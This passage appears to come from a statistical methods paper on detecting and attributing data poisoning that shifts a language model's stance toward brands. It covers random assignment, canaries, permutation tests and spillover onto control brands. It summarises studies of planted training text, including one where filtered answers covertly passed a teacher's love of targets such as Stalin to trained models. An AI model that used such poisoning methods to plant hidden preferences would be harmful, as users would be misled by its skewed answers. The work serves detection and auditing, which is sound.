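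On HellaSwag, one of those benchmarks, a before-and-after comparison can mislead because the unpoisoned run's score also fell. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a description of everyday events. The original 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.529. The four poisoned versions fell by 0.17 or 0.18 at their lowest checkpoints, and the unpoisoned run fell by 0.15 to 0.17 at its later checkpoints. Churina and colleagues describe the unpoisoned run's decline as much milder and blame the poison for the damage, but their figures suggest that continued training caused nearly all of it at this model size. The 7-billion-parameter models lost more, but they had no unpoisoned run for comparison.

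### What timing adds to attribution

Timing is most useful for ruling out a cause. If the gap between a brand and its controls appeared before the model was trained on the first planted page, the planted pages cannot have caused it. This test requires a reliable record of the data order and enough checkpoints to determine when the gap appeared.

A gap that opens soon after the poison is introduced is weaker evidence, because a new corpus may have been added or the learning rate may have fallen at the same time. The evidence is stronger if the planted text came in several separate bursts, because the gap should then widen after each burst and perhaps narrow in between as the model forgets. General drift would not be expected to produce that pattern.

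The planted text may still be responsible even if the model's stance does not change immediately. If preferences can stay level for a long time and then flip, a model might train on most of the planted text before its stance visibly changes. An investigator who looked only at the checkpoint after the first burst would see no change. Looking only at the checkpoints around the flip might lead the investigator to attribute it to whatever text the model was training on at the time.

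## Random assignment and how sure the estimate is

The experimenter should choose at random which brands the planted text will praise. To do this, the experimenter sorts similar brands into pairs, using the matching variables described earlier, and tosses a coin for each pair. The training data then includes planted text praising the brand that wins the toss and none about its partner. The estimate for a pair is the poisoned brand's score minus its partner's.

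Suppose Tarnwick and Ostrel form a pair, and Ostrel would have finished 4 points ahead without any poison because reviewers liked its latest model. The estimate is then 4 points too high if the coin toss gives Ostrel the poison and 4 points too low if Tarnwick gets it. These errors average zero, so the toss doesn't systematically favour either side, but in a single experiment the errors of different pairs cancel only partly. Closer matching reduces the error that remains. Over 25 pairs, typical differences of 4 points leave an error of about 0.8 points ($4/\sqrt{25}$), while differences of 15 points, which careless pairing might produce, leave about 3.

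Zhang and colleagues also chose at random which product in each pair to promote, but their planted text praised one product at the other's expense, so it named both. Here the planted text names only one member of each pair, so the other can serve as a control.

### Canaries and the false-positive rate

A random draw also tells the experimenter how often a test would find an effect that does not exist. This use of chance comes from research on memorisation. Carlini, Liu and colleagues, in *The Secret Sharer* (2018), added "canaries" to training data, such as the words "The random number is" followed by random digits. After training, they ranked the inserted number among all the numbers they could have inserted, from the most to the least probable according to the model. If the model has learned nothing from the canary, the number is equally likely to hold any rank. They expressed the result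 as

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of possible canaries. With a million possibilities, first place gives an exposure of about 20, and a place halfway down the list gives 1. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, points out that even random guessing gives an average of about 1.44, because the logarithm gives extra weight to lucky ranks. Jagielski prefers the median, which is 1 under random guessing.

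Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) base an argument about evidence on this idea in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. They consider a writer who wants to convince a judge that a company trained its model on a particular article. Even if the writer's test gives a striking result, the judge needs to know the test's false-positive rate, which is how often it would flag a model that had not trained on the article. Measuring that rate directly would require training many models on the company's data with the article removed, and only the company has that data.

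Some researchers instead try the test on texts that the model cannot have read, such as articles published after its training data were collected. But those articles mention later events, which alone may make the model respond to them differently. Zhang, Das and colleagues also give a hypothetical example of a deeper problem. Suppose that, without training on the article, a model would predict it perfectly in half of all possible training runs and badly in the other half, but would predict every other article badly in every run. If a good prediction is treated as proof against the company, the false-positive rate is 50%, yet trying the test on the other articles suggests a rate of zero. Similarly, a brand whose score swings by 10 points from one clean run to the next could look poisoned beside twenty controls whose scores hardly change.

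Drawing the target at random solves this. If the experimenter draws it from a set $\mathcal{X}$, each member having the same chance, and the test reports an effect whenever the target ranks among the top *k*, then

$$\text{false-positive rate} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

Whatever the model is like, only *k* members of the set can hold the top *k* ranks, and if the poisoning has no effect, those members are no more likely to be drawn than any others. The erratic brand may still be in the set, but in a set of 20 it has only a 1 in 20 chance of being drawn.

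The guarantee fails if the draw influences the rest of the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling drew the name "Harry Potter" from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model trained without the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan sites that use the name. Similarly, shoppers or journalists can repeat praise planted on the open web, so a model trained without the planted pages might still pick up the campaign's message. An experimenter who inserts the text directly into the training data avoids this problem.

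Such experiments would be very expensive if each random draw needed its own training run. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), toss a separate coin for each of many canaries, train one model on the canaries selected, and use the rest for comparison. This works best when each canary strongly changes its own score and barely changes the others', as *Detectability without Interference* (2026) notes. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models for studying memorisation, includes a test for interference between kinds of inserted text. Its main altered models were trained with three kinds, and three further models were trained with one kind each.

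### A coin toss for each of 7,814 pairs

Banaei and colleagues assigned documents by coin flip in a rerun of OLMo 2 1B's official mid-training stage of 50 billion tokens. Most of the documents were arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. The researchers grouped documents from the same source by length, sorted each group by how difficult the documents were for the model before the stage began, and paired neighbours. They then inserted one randomly chosen document from each of the 7,814 pairs. The inserted documents replaced official training text and made up 0.135% of the tokens. The Allen Institute's run with the same seed had used the official text in the same order, so it served as the clean twin, and the researchers had to run the stage only once.

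If $L_M(d)$ is the average log-probability per token that model *M* gives document *d*, the document's gain is

$$\tau(d) = L_{\text{treated}}(d) - L_{\text{twin}}(d)$$

and the estimate over *N* pairs is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{[\tau(a_1) - \tau(b_1)] + \dots + [\tau(a_N) - \tau(b_N)]}{N}$$

where $a_i$ is the inserted document of pair *i* and $b_i$ its held-out partner.

The effect given earlier for unseen documents inserted once, 0.0221 nats per token, makes each token about 2% more probable. A comparison with the twin alone would have greatly overstated the effect for arXiv papers, because even those that were never inserted gained 0.0421 nats relative to the twin, while insertion itself added only 0.0232. Papers from arXiv supplied 90% of the inserted tokens, so the model had probably become better at predicting such papers in general, a form of spillover covered in the next section. Differences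 in hardware and software between the two runs may also have contributed.

Subtracting the partner's gain removes this shared improvement on average, but only because the partner comes from the same source. Banaei and colleagues compared held-out StackExchange posts with 13 arXiv papers they had never inserted. In more than 99.9% of trials, the test falsely indicated that the model had trained on the papers, an error that adding more papers would not have corrected.

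Random assignment also doesn't correct for measuring the two sides differently. In 278 pairs, the researchers inserted and scored one paper as LaTeX, the code used to typeset it, but scored its partner as text extracted from a PDF. The twin had trained on neither paper, yet its scores alone could separate the two groups fairly well, so the researchers left these pairs out of their pooled results. A stance experiment would repeat this mistake if it used one set of questions for the poisoned brands and another for their partners.

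#### How many pairs the test needed

A test's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of pairs is approximately

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{d}\right)^2$$

where *d* is the average within-pair difference divided by its standard deviation. Banaei and colleagues compared three possible baselines:

| Baseline model | *d* | Pairs needed |
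|---|---|---|
| Exact twin | 0.71 | 13 |
| Same recipe and data, another seed | 0.68 | 14 |
| Checkpoint saved before the stage | 0.27 | 87 |

(The last row is calculated from the unrounded ratio.) Changing the seed increased the number of pairs needed by only one because it added little noise. On text that was not inserted in either run, two official runs with different seeds differed with a standard deviation of 0.0075 nats. That accounts for about 12% of the variance in the within-pair differences. The earlier checkpoint had not been trained on any of the stage's data, so the comparison with it also includes whatever each document gained from the other 50 billion tokens. The researchers added these power calculations after fixing their original plan and describe them as exploratory.

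The checkpoints also allowed a test of parallel trends. At the last checkpoint before a document's insertion, the average within-pair difference was never more than 0.0011 nats from zero. It jumped after the insertion and then faded. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates, the difference peaked at 0.0843 nats and about 21% of that remained at the end, while for those inserted after update 20,000 it peaked at only 0.0217 nats but 82% remained. Both groups ended near 0.018 nats, so measuring only the final model would suggest that no forgetting had occurred.

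#### Text likelihood is not stance

Banaei and colleagues then put both models through the official post-training recipe. The effect fell to 70% of its original size after supervised fine-tuning, recovered to 90% after preference optimisation, and was 89% after reinforcement learning. However, the effect varied more from pair to pair, and *d* fell from 0.71 to 0.55, so by the formula above about 21 pairs would be needed. The pairs with the largest effects also changed, and the correlation between a pair's effect before and after post-training was only 0.32.

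These results all measure how well a model predicts a document's text, not the model's stance, and there is reason to expect stance to behave differently. In Graf and colleagues' model of similar size, only 14% of the stance effect remained after fine-tuning at the highest poison rate. Their stance scores levelled off as the dose rose, whereas the likelihood effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32. The 13 pairs are therefore no guide to how many brands a stance experiment needs. If planted praise raised stance by 5 points on average and the within-pair differences had a standard deviation of 10, *d* would be 0.5 and the experiment would need 25 pairs.

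The estimate is also for the combined effect of inserting 7,814 documents, in one model with a billion parameters. Inserting a single document might have had a different effect.

### Testing by reassigning the labels

If the planted text has no effect on any brand, every score would have been the same however the coins had landed, and only the labels "poisoned" and "unpoisoned" would have differed. Under this assumption, the experimenter can calculate the estimate that every other set of tosses would have given. The p-value is the share of all possible sets, including the real one, whose estimate is at least as large as the one observed. Fisher proposed this kind of test in 1935, and it requires no assumption about how the noise is distributed.

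With five pairs, the coins can land in $2^5 = 32$ ways. Suppose the poisoned brand beats its partner by 6, 3, 8, 2 and 5 points, an average of 4.8. Reversing the labels in any pair makes its difference negative, so no other set of tosses gives an average as high. The p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03, which is the smallest that five pairs can give. If the fourth difference had been −1 instead of 2, reversing that pair would have produced a higher average than the real one, and the p-value would have been 2/32, or about 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

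The 1/32 also depends on having decided in advance to look only for a rise, which an experimenter who plants praise can reasonably predict. A test that also counts falls has a minimum p-value of $2/2^n$ for *n* pairs, as *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) sets out for a test of the same form. With five pairs that minimum is 1/16, so the experimenter needs at least six to reach 1/32.

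If we assume the effect is equal for every brand, the same procedure also gives a range for its size. We subtract a supposed effect from each difference and run the test again. In the example, subtracting any effect below 2 points leaves all five differences positive, which gives a p-value of 1/32 and rules that effect out. We can therefore be about 97% confident that the effect is at least 2 points, although the average difference was 4.8 points.

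Pairing reduces the number of possible assignments. If the experimenter drew five brands out of ten without pairing them, there would be

$$\frac{10!}{5!\,5!} = 252$$

possible draws, and the smallest p-value would be 1/252. But the comparison would then include all the differences that pairing removes, so a real effect might be harder to see. With dozens of brands, either design allows more than enough assignments.

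#### One target among several controls

If there is only one target, the experimenter can treat each control in turn as the target, as in the placebo comparison described earlier, and see where the real target ranks. With *K* controls, the smallest possible p-value is

$$\frac{1}{K+1}$$

so it takes 19 controls to reach 0.05. Tarnwick had three in the earlier example, and even a rise of 50 points could not have brought the p-value below 1/4.

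When the target is ranked against the controls, it has to count as one of the possible draws. Leaving it out gives a p-value of zero whenever the target comes first, and *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) warns that researchers sometimes claim significance this way. The real assignment also has to be counted when there are too many assignments to list and a computer samples them at random. Phipson and Smyth, in *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), found that leaving it out typically understates the p-value by about one divided by the number of samples. Banaei and colleagues sampled 100,000 sets of tosses, and none gave an average as large as theirs. They reported a p-value below 0.00001 and noted that this reflects the number of samples rather than the strength of the evidence.

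The published stance experiments differ greatly in how small a p-value such a test could give. Graf and colleagues used three pairs of companies, so their p-value could not have fallen below 1/8 even if they had tossed a fresh coin for each pair. Zhang and colleagues did choose the favoured side at random, and their 50 product pairs allow more than a quadrillion assignments.

In a real poisoning case, the target is not chosen at random. The p-value is valid only if each control was equally likely to have been the target. *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (2025), an economics paper that compares one city with others, states this assumption openly. Like parallel trends, the assumption is doubtful if the company is also promoting itself in other ways. An investigator can still report that the target rose more than any of 19 similar brands. This is useful evidence,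 but it does not mean that the chance of a false accusation is 5%.

### Why hundreds of prompts are not hundreds of observations

An experimenter can easily ask a model 200 questions about Tarnwick, but a single coin flip assigned Tarnwick to its condition, and the model was trained only once. If Tarnwick had good press that year, or if this training run happened to favour it, most of the 200 answers will reflect that. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) write in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that one reason to treat observations as a group is that they received their treatment as a group, which is true of all the prompts about one brand.

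The usual measure of the loss is the design effect,

$$1 + \rho(n-1)$$

where *n* is the number of prompts per brand and *ρ* is the correlation between answers about the same brand. With 200 prompts and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 20.9. The 200 answers then say as much about brands in general as about 10 answers on 10 different brands would, and adding prompts cannot raise that figure above 10. Miller, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), recommends clustered standard errors, which take this correlation into account. If all the answers in a group agree perfectly, the group counts as one observation, and if they are unrelated, each answer counts separately.

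Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, puts the usual minimum at about 50 groups and reports that a nominal 5% test gives false alarms 8% to 12% of the time with 11 to 20 groups. With a handful of brands, a test that reassigns labels is often safer, as long as all the prompts about a brand change label together. *Inference in Cluster Randomized Trials with Matched Pairs* (2022) describes such a test. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb caution in *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) that these tests perform poorly when the treated groups are systematically larger or smaller than the others, so every brand should get the same number of prompts.

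#### More prompts, more runs or more brands

Some errors recur in every run, such as one brand's better press, while others belong to a single run or a single prompt. Let $\sigma_b$, $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_q$ be the standard deviations of these three errors in a within-pair difference. With *B* pairs, *R* runs and *Q* new prompts per pair in each run, and the same brand of each pair poisoned every time, the standard error of the estimate is

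$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{B} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{BR} + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{BRQ}}$$

The table uses invented values of 4, 3 and 60 points. The last three rows all use ten times as many prompts in total as the first.

| Brand pairs | Runs | Prompts per pair and run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 6.6 points |
| 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 5.2 points |
| 1 | 10 | 200 | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 1 | 200 | 2.1 points |

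Adding more pairs reduces the standard error most, and it requires no extra training if the pairs can share a run without affecting one another. An experimenter who treated the 2,000 prompts in the second row as independent would report a standard error of 1.3 points instead of 5.2.

Any claim about training in general still requires extra seeds. One run can show that a particular model changed, but not how much the result would vary if someone repeated the training. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which released repeated pretraining runs of the language model BERT, proposes a method that accounts for uncertainty from both the seeds and the test questions. It randomly samples the seeds and, separately, the test questions, allowing repeats in both, then recalculates the result. It repeats this process many times. The method needs more than one seed to estimate how much results vary between training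 runs.

It can take many runs to detect a modest effect. If *σ* is the standard deviation between seeds and *Δ* the effect to detect, a two-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power needs about

$$\frac{2(1.96+1.28)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs with the poison and as many without it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 4.4 points between fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, which was larger than the effect of any change in data or recipe that it tested. At that level of noise, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs on each side, and 3.2 points takes about 40. Three runs are also too few to measure the noise itself, because they are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

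In Graf and colleagues' largest tuned model, the highest poison rate had an effect of 2.6 points. If that average varied between seeds by 2 points, confirming an effect of this size would take about 13 poisoned and 13 clean runs. Small models take less compute to repeat but may misrepresent how much results vary between seeds. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models trained with different seeds become more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never do.

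If the budget covers only two runs, the experimenter can reverse every coin toss in the second one. Tarnwick then gets the planted praise in the first run and Ostrel gets it in the second. Let $T_1$ and $T_2$ be Tarnwick's final scores in the two runs, and $O_1$ and $O_2$ Ostrel's. The estimate for the pair is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(T_1 - O_1) + (O_2 - T_2)\right]$$

If Ostrel would have finished 4 points ahead in both runs without poisoning, those 4 points cancel exactly instead of only on average. Each run is also the unpoisoned comparison for half of the brands, so the two runs take no more training than one poisoned run and a clean twin.

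## When the poison also moves the controls

Choosing which brand to praise by coin toss does not prevent the planted praise from affecting the other brand. If praise for Tarnwick also improves the model's stance towards Ostrel, Ostrel's score no longer shows what Tarnwick's would have been without the poison. This spillover violates the assumption that statisticians call "no interference". Adding more pairs or runs does not reduce the resulting error.

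Suppose that the target and a control would both have drifted by *D* without the poison. The poison adds *τ* to the target's score, and it adds a fraction *s* of that to the control's. (In the earlier formulas, *s* was the spillover in points.) Subtracting one change from the other gives

$$(D+\tau)-(D+s\tau)=(1-s)\,\tau$$

If the poison raises HP by 10 points and Canon by 3, *s* is 0.3 and the estimate is 7. If *s* is 1, the estimate is zero no matter how strong the poison is. Poison that lowers a rival makes *s* negative. If it raises HP by 10 points and lowers Epson by 4, using Epson as the control gives *s* = −0.4 and an estimate of 14.

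With several controls, *s* is the weighted average of their fractions. Blending controls can therefore dilute the spillover onto one brand, whereas using only the nearest neighbour as a control carries all of its spillover into the estimate.

### When one score compares two rivals

In the swapped-name test, a higher score for HP over Epson could mean that HP rose, that Epson fell, or that both rose and HP rose more. In this invented example, a fixed rater scores the model's descriptions of each brand separately, and the table shows how far the poisoned run's scores differ from the clean run's.

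| What the planted text did | HP | Epson | Canon | HP's lead over Epson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved HP's reputation | +12 | 0 | 0 | +12 |
| Damaged Epson's reputation | 0 | −12 | 0 | +12 |
| Improved all printer brands, HP most | +20 | +8 | +8 | +12 |

The lead is the same in every row, but the separate scores differ. In the last row, Canon rose as much as Epson. The planted text never mentions Canon, so the cause is probably something that affected printer brands generally rather than the text about Epson.

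At least one score has to rate each brand on its own, because a test that only compares brands cannot detect a change they all share. In both the first row and the last, HP gains 12 points on Canon and Epson gains none, so further swapped-name tests against Canon would not distinguish the two rows. The paired-brand experiments of Zhang and colleagues and of Graf and colleagues have the same limit, because a wider gap between two brands does not show which of them moved.

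Criticising a rival may not lower its score. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) tested how product reviews in a prompt affect a model's choice between products. When the review was about the inferior product, all five models favoured that product more, whether the review praised or criticised it. Changing which product the review discussed shifted the probabilities by 16.89 points, compared with only 2.19 for changing criticism to praise. Training data may affect a model differently from text in a prompt, but an investigator should measure the sign of *s* rather than assume it.

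The uninvolved brand also needs its own score, not just a share of the model's choices. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and matching models on the true ones. A fixed rule then picked a capital from eight cities, using each model's yes-or-no answers about groups of four. For Gemma 2 9B, training on false capitals made the picks 26.4 points less accurate than training on true ones, but raised picks of the planted city by only 10.3 points. The other 16.1 points went to other cities. This can happen when some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, because the rule may then pick a city that fits neither. A brand could likewise be chosen more often without any improvement in the model's stance towards it.

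### How far the effects of training spread

The strongest evidence that related entities can move together comes from Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*. They told a "teacher" model to love a target entity and to answer ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset as briefly as possible. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns connected with the target, or in which another model detected favourable sentiment. The remaining answers looked harmless. One, for example, converted 15°C to 59°F. They trained other models on these answers, and controls on answers the same teacher gave without being told to love the target.

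The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. Draganov and colleagues asked each trained model for its favourite religion, president, leader or country in about 50 different ways. With Gemma 3 as the teacher, the 16 poisoned models named the target in 51% of answers on average, compared with 0.25% for the clean models. A broader score also counted a few related names. The table shows some of the results with that teacher.

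| Target | Related names | Model trained | Target named | Target or related name | The same after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | Christianity, Eastern Orthodoxy | OLMo 2 | 42% | 92% | 0% |
| Stalin | Lenin, Putin, Khrushchev | GPT-4.1 | 16% | 47% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | Ireland | GPT-4.1 | 44% | 52% | 2% |
| Reagan | Bush, Coolidge | GPT-4.1 | 84% | 84% | 0% |

In the first row, about 50% of answers gave a related name without naming Catholicism. An investigator who used those names as the control would subtract a rise of 50 points from a rise of 42 and get −8, so a successful campaign for Catholicism would look like a campaign against it. Christianity may not count as a separate entity here, since it includes Catholicism. But Lenin, Putin and Khrushchev are clearly separate from Stalin, and together they rose by about 31 points while Stalin rose by 16.

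The Reagan result does not show that Bush and Coolidge were unaffected. Each question asks for one favourite, so if Reagan gets 84% of the answers, everyone else must share the remaining 16%. Separate ratings of each president would show whether the model also became more favourable to the other two. The gaps in the table are approximate because the broader and narrower scores did not always come from the same answers. In a few runs the broader score was lower than the narrower one, which would otherwise be impossible.

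These datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers, a far higher proportion than anyone could plant in pretraining. They still show a weakness in the usual way of choosing controls, which is to exclude every entity named in the planted text. Here the filters had removed explicit references to the target, so anyone searching for names would have kept the related entities as controls too.

Draganov and colleagues also trained models towards each of 30 public figures and asked every model the same 50 questions. Their results table gives the change in how often each model named its own target. For the largest model, this ranged from a rise of 54 points for Neil Armstrong to a fall of 4 for Isaac Newton. The same answers could fill a 30-by-30 table showing how training towards each figure affected how often the models named the other 29.

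Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, built a table of this kind for 24 traits, such as cooperation and power-seeking. They used prompts, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to strengthen one trait at a time, then measured all of them. The median ratio of the average change in the other traits, ignoring direction, to the change in the intended trait was 0.27. If brands behaved like traits, a typical *s* would be about 0.27 in size and could be positive or negative.

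Some of that quarter is general drift rather than spillover. Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned models on examples designed to strengthen no particular trait. In one of the three models, Qwen3.5-9B, this shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover did. Tian and Rizoiu found that drift made up an even larger share of the change in a test of general knowledge. After training on false capitals, Qwen3.5-9B-Base scored 4.39 points lower than before, but only 0.31 points lower than its truthful twin, a difference within the noise. Without the twin, nearly all of this drift would have looked like damage from the false statements to the model's knowledge of other subjects.

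Researchers may also mistake an effect for spillover when the training data contained text about the other entity too. In Waight and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5 gave warmer answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese. Chinese-language sources also cover those countries, so the model may have learned these stances directly.

Spillover generally weakens with distance but may not disappear. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, the misplaced use of words such as "vermilion" was much weaker on questions about unrelated themes, such as countries or jobs, but still present. Banaei and colleagues' model also improved on arXiv papers that they had never inserted.

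Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, closely measured the decline for "unlearning", training meant to remove a model's knowledge of a topic. They generated 352,961 questions on Wikipedia articles at various distances from 584 topics connected with biological weapons. For all eight unlearning methods, accuracy fell most near the removed topics, but two methods caused large losses at every distance. The curves of accuracy by distance were nearly identical across four model families, which suggests that they depend more on the training method than on the model.

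### Testing candidates before the main run

Bordt and Pawelczyk needed to rule out spillover because they placed ten experiments in one pretraining run. If one experiment changed another's result, they could not have attributed the outcomes separately. They define independence in terms of every set of experiments that might share the run. Let $Y_i^{A}$ be the outcome of experiment *i* when the run contains the experiments in set *A*. The experiments are independent if

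$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \overset{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\}\cup B}$$

for every experiment *i* and every set *B* of the others, where the symbol means "has the same distribution as". In words, adding other experiments makes no difference to the outcome of experiment *i*.

Nobody could afford to pretrain a model on every combination, so they used short runs from a checkpoint instead. In each run, data from a single experiment replaced about 1% of the usual text. The results fill a table whose entries are

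$$Y_i^{\{j\}} - Y_i^{\emptyset}$$

or the change in outcome *i* after training on the data of experiment *j*. A further row comes from training on all the data together, which can reveal some effects that appear only in combination. The method suited every experiment except one, on verbatim memorisation.

An investigator could screen control entities in the same way. They would start two short training runs from a checkpoint saved before the poison, one with praise for HP and the other with neutral text in its place. The difference in a brand's score between the two runs estimates how much the praise affects that brand, since any drift the runs share cancels out. Suppose the run with praise raises HP's score by 20 points relative to the other run, Canon's by 5 and Brother's by 1. Then *s* is 0.25 for Canon and 0.05 for Brother, so Brother is the safer control.

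The fraction is more useful than the number of points because the screening dose is much stronger than a real one, but the fraction may still change with the dose. The screen will overstate *s* if Canon's score keeps rising at high doses while HP's levels off, as the target's did in Graf and colleagues' larger untuned models. A brief run may also miss spillover that builds up slowly, and a result of 1 point with a standard error of 2 does not rule out spillover to a brand.

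Outsiders who lack the right checkpoint could use an open model instead. When Hunter and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning to different models, the spillover in one correlated with the spillover in another at 0.71. Within the same model, the spillover from fine-tuning correlated with the spillover from reinforcement learning at only 0.42, so copying the training method seems more important than copying the model.

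The screen has to use praise for the actual target, because praise for HP may shift Canon even if praise for Canon leaves HP unchanged. Hunter and colleagues found that fine-tuning spillover in one direction predicted the reverse poorly, with a correlation of 0.18. Judgement is also a poor substitute for measurement, since Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts of the spillover correlated with the results at about 0.35. Some effects were hard to foresee, as when fine-tuning for cooperation made the models more willing to help with harmful requests.

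### Near, middle and distant controls

An investigator can use several sets of controls, grouped by how similar they are to the target. For HP, the most similar set might contain other printer brands, the next set makers of keyboards and monitors, and the least similar set running-shoe brands. The investigator must choose the sets before seeing any results. Software that compares texts can help sort long lists, but a person should check the sorting. When Rinberg and colleagues ranked articles by similarity to Agent Orange, the herbicide, an article about an album of the same name came first and one about blood oranges came sixth.

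Let $D_T$ be the target's drift, $D_k$ the average drift of ring *k*, and $s_k$ the fraction of the effect that spills onto that ring. In a single poisoned run, comparing the target with the ring gives

$$\hat\tau_k = \tau + (D_T-D_k) - s_k\tau$$

The near ring usually has the smallest drift error, $D_T-D_k$, because similar brands drift alike. It also usually has the largest spillover error, $s_k\tau$, so using more distant controls reduces spillover but leaves more drift in the estimate.

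In the following invented example, the true effect is 12 points. The first two columns show changes since the checkpoint that both runs started from.

| | Clean run | Poisoned run | Poisoned minus clean | Estimate from the poisoned run alone | Estimate from both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP | +8 | +20 | 12 | – | – |
| Near ring | +7 | +10 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Middle ring | +4 | +5 | 1 | 15 | 11 |
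| Distant ring | +1 | +1 | 0 | 19 | 12 |

With only the poisoned run, the near ring gives the best estimate despite its spillover, because the other rings miss too much of the drift. With both runs, the distant ring is best. The clean twin already accounts for HP's own drift, so the controls no longer need to drift like HP. They only need to remove anything that affected the whole poisoned run, and running shoes can do that without absorbing much of the praise for printers. But a distant ring would not correct an error specific to printers, such as a judge that favours longer answers when only the answers about printers have grown longer.

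The pattern of differences between the two runs also helps identify their cause. Here the differences fall from 3 points to 1 to 0 as the rings become more distant, as spillover would usually cause. If every ring had risen by 3 points, run noise or a generally warmer tone would be more likely, and we could reasonably subtract the 3 points from HP's rise to measure the effect specific to HP. Brands also vary by chance, so each ring needs enough of them to make a difference of a few points meaningful.

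An outsider without a clean twin sees only the estimates of 10, 15 and 19, and cannot tell how much of the spread comes from drift and how much from spillover. If a screen on an open model suggests that *s* is between 0 and 0.3 for the near ring, dividing the estimate of 10 by 1 − *s* gives a range of 10 to about 14 points. That range accounts for spillover but not for the difference in drift between HP and the other printer brands.
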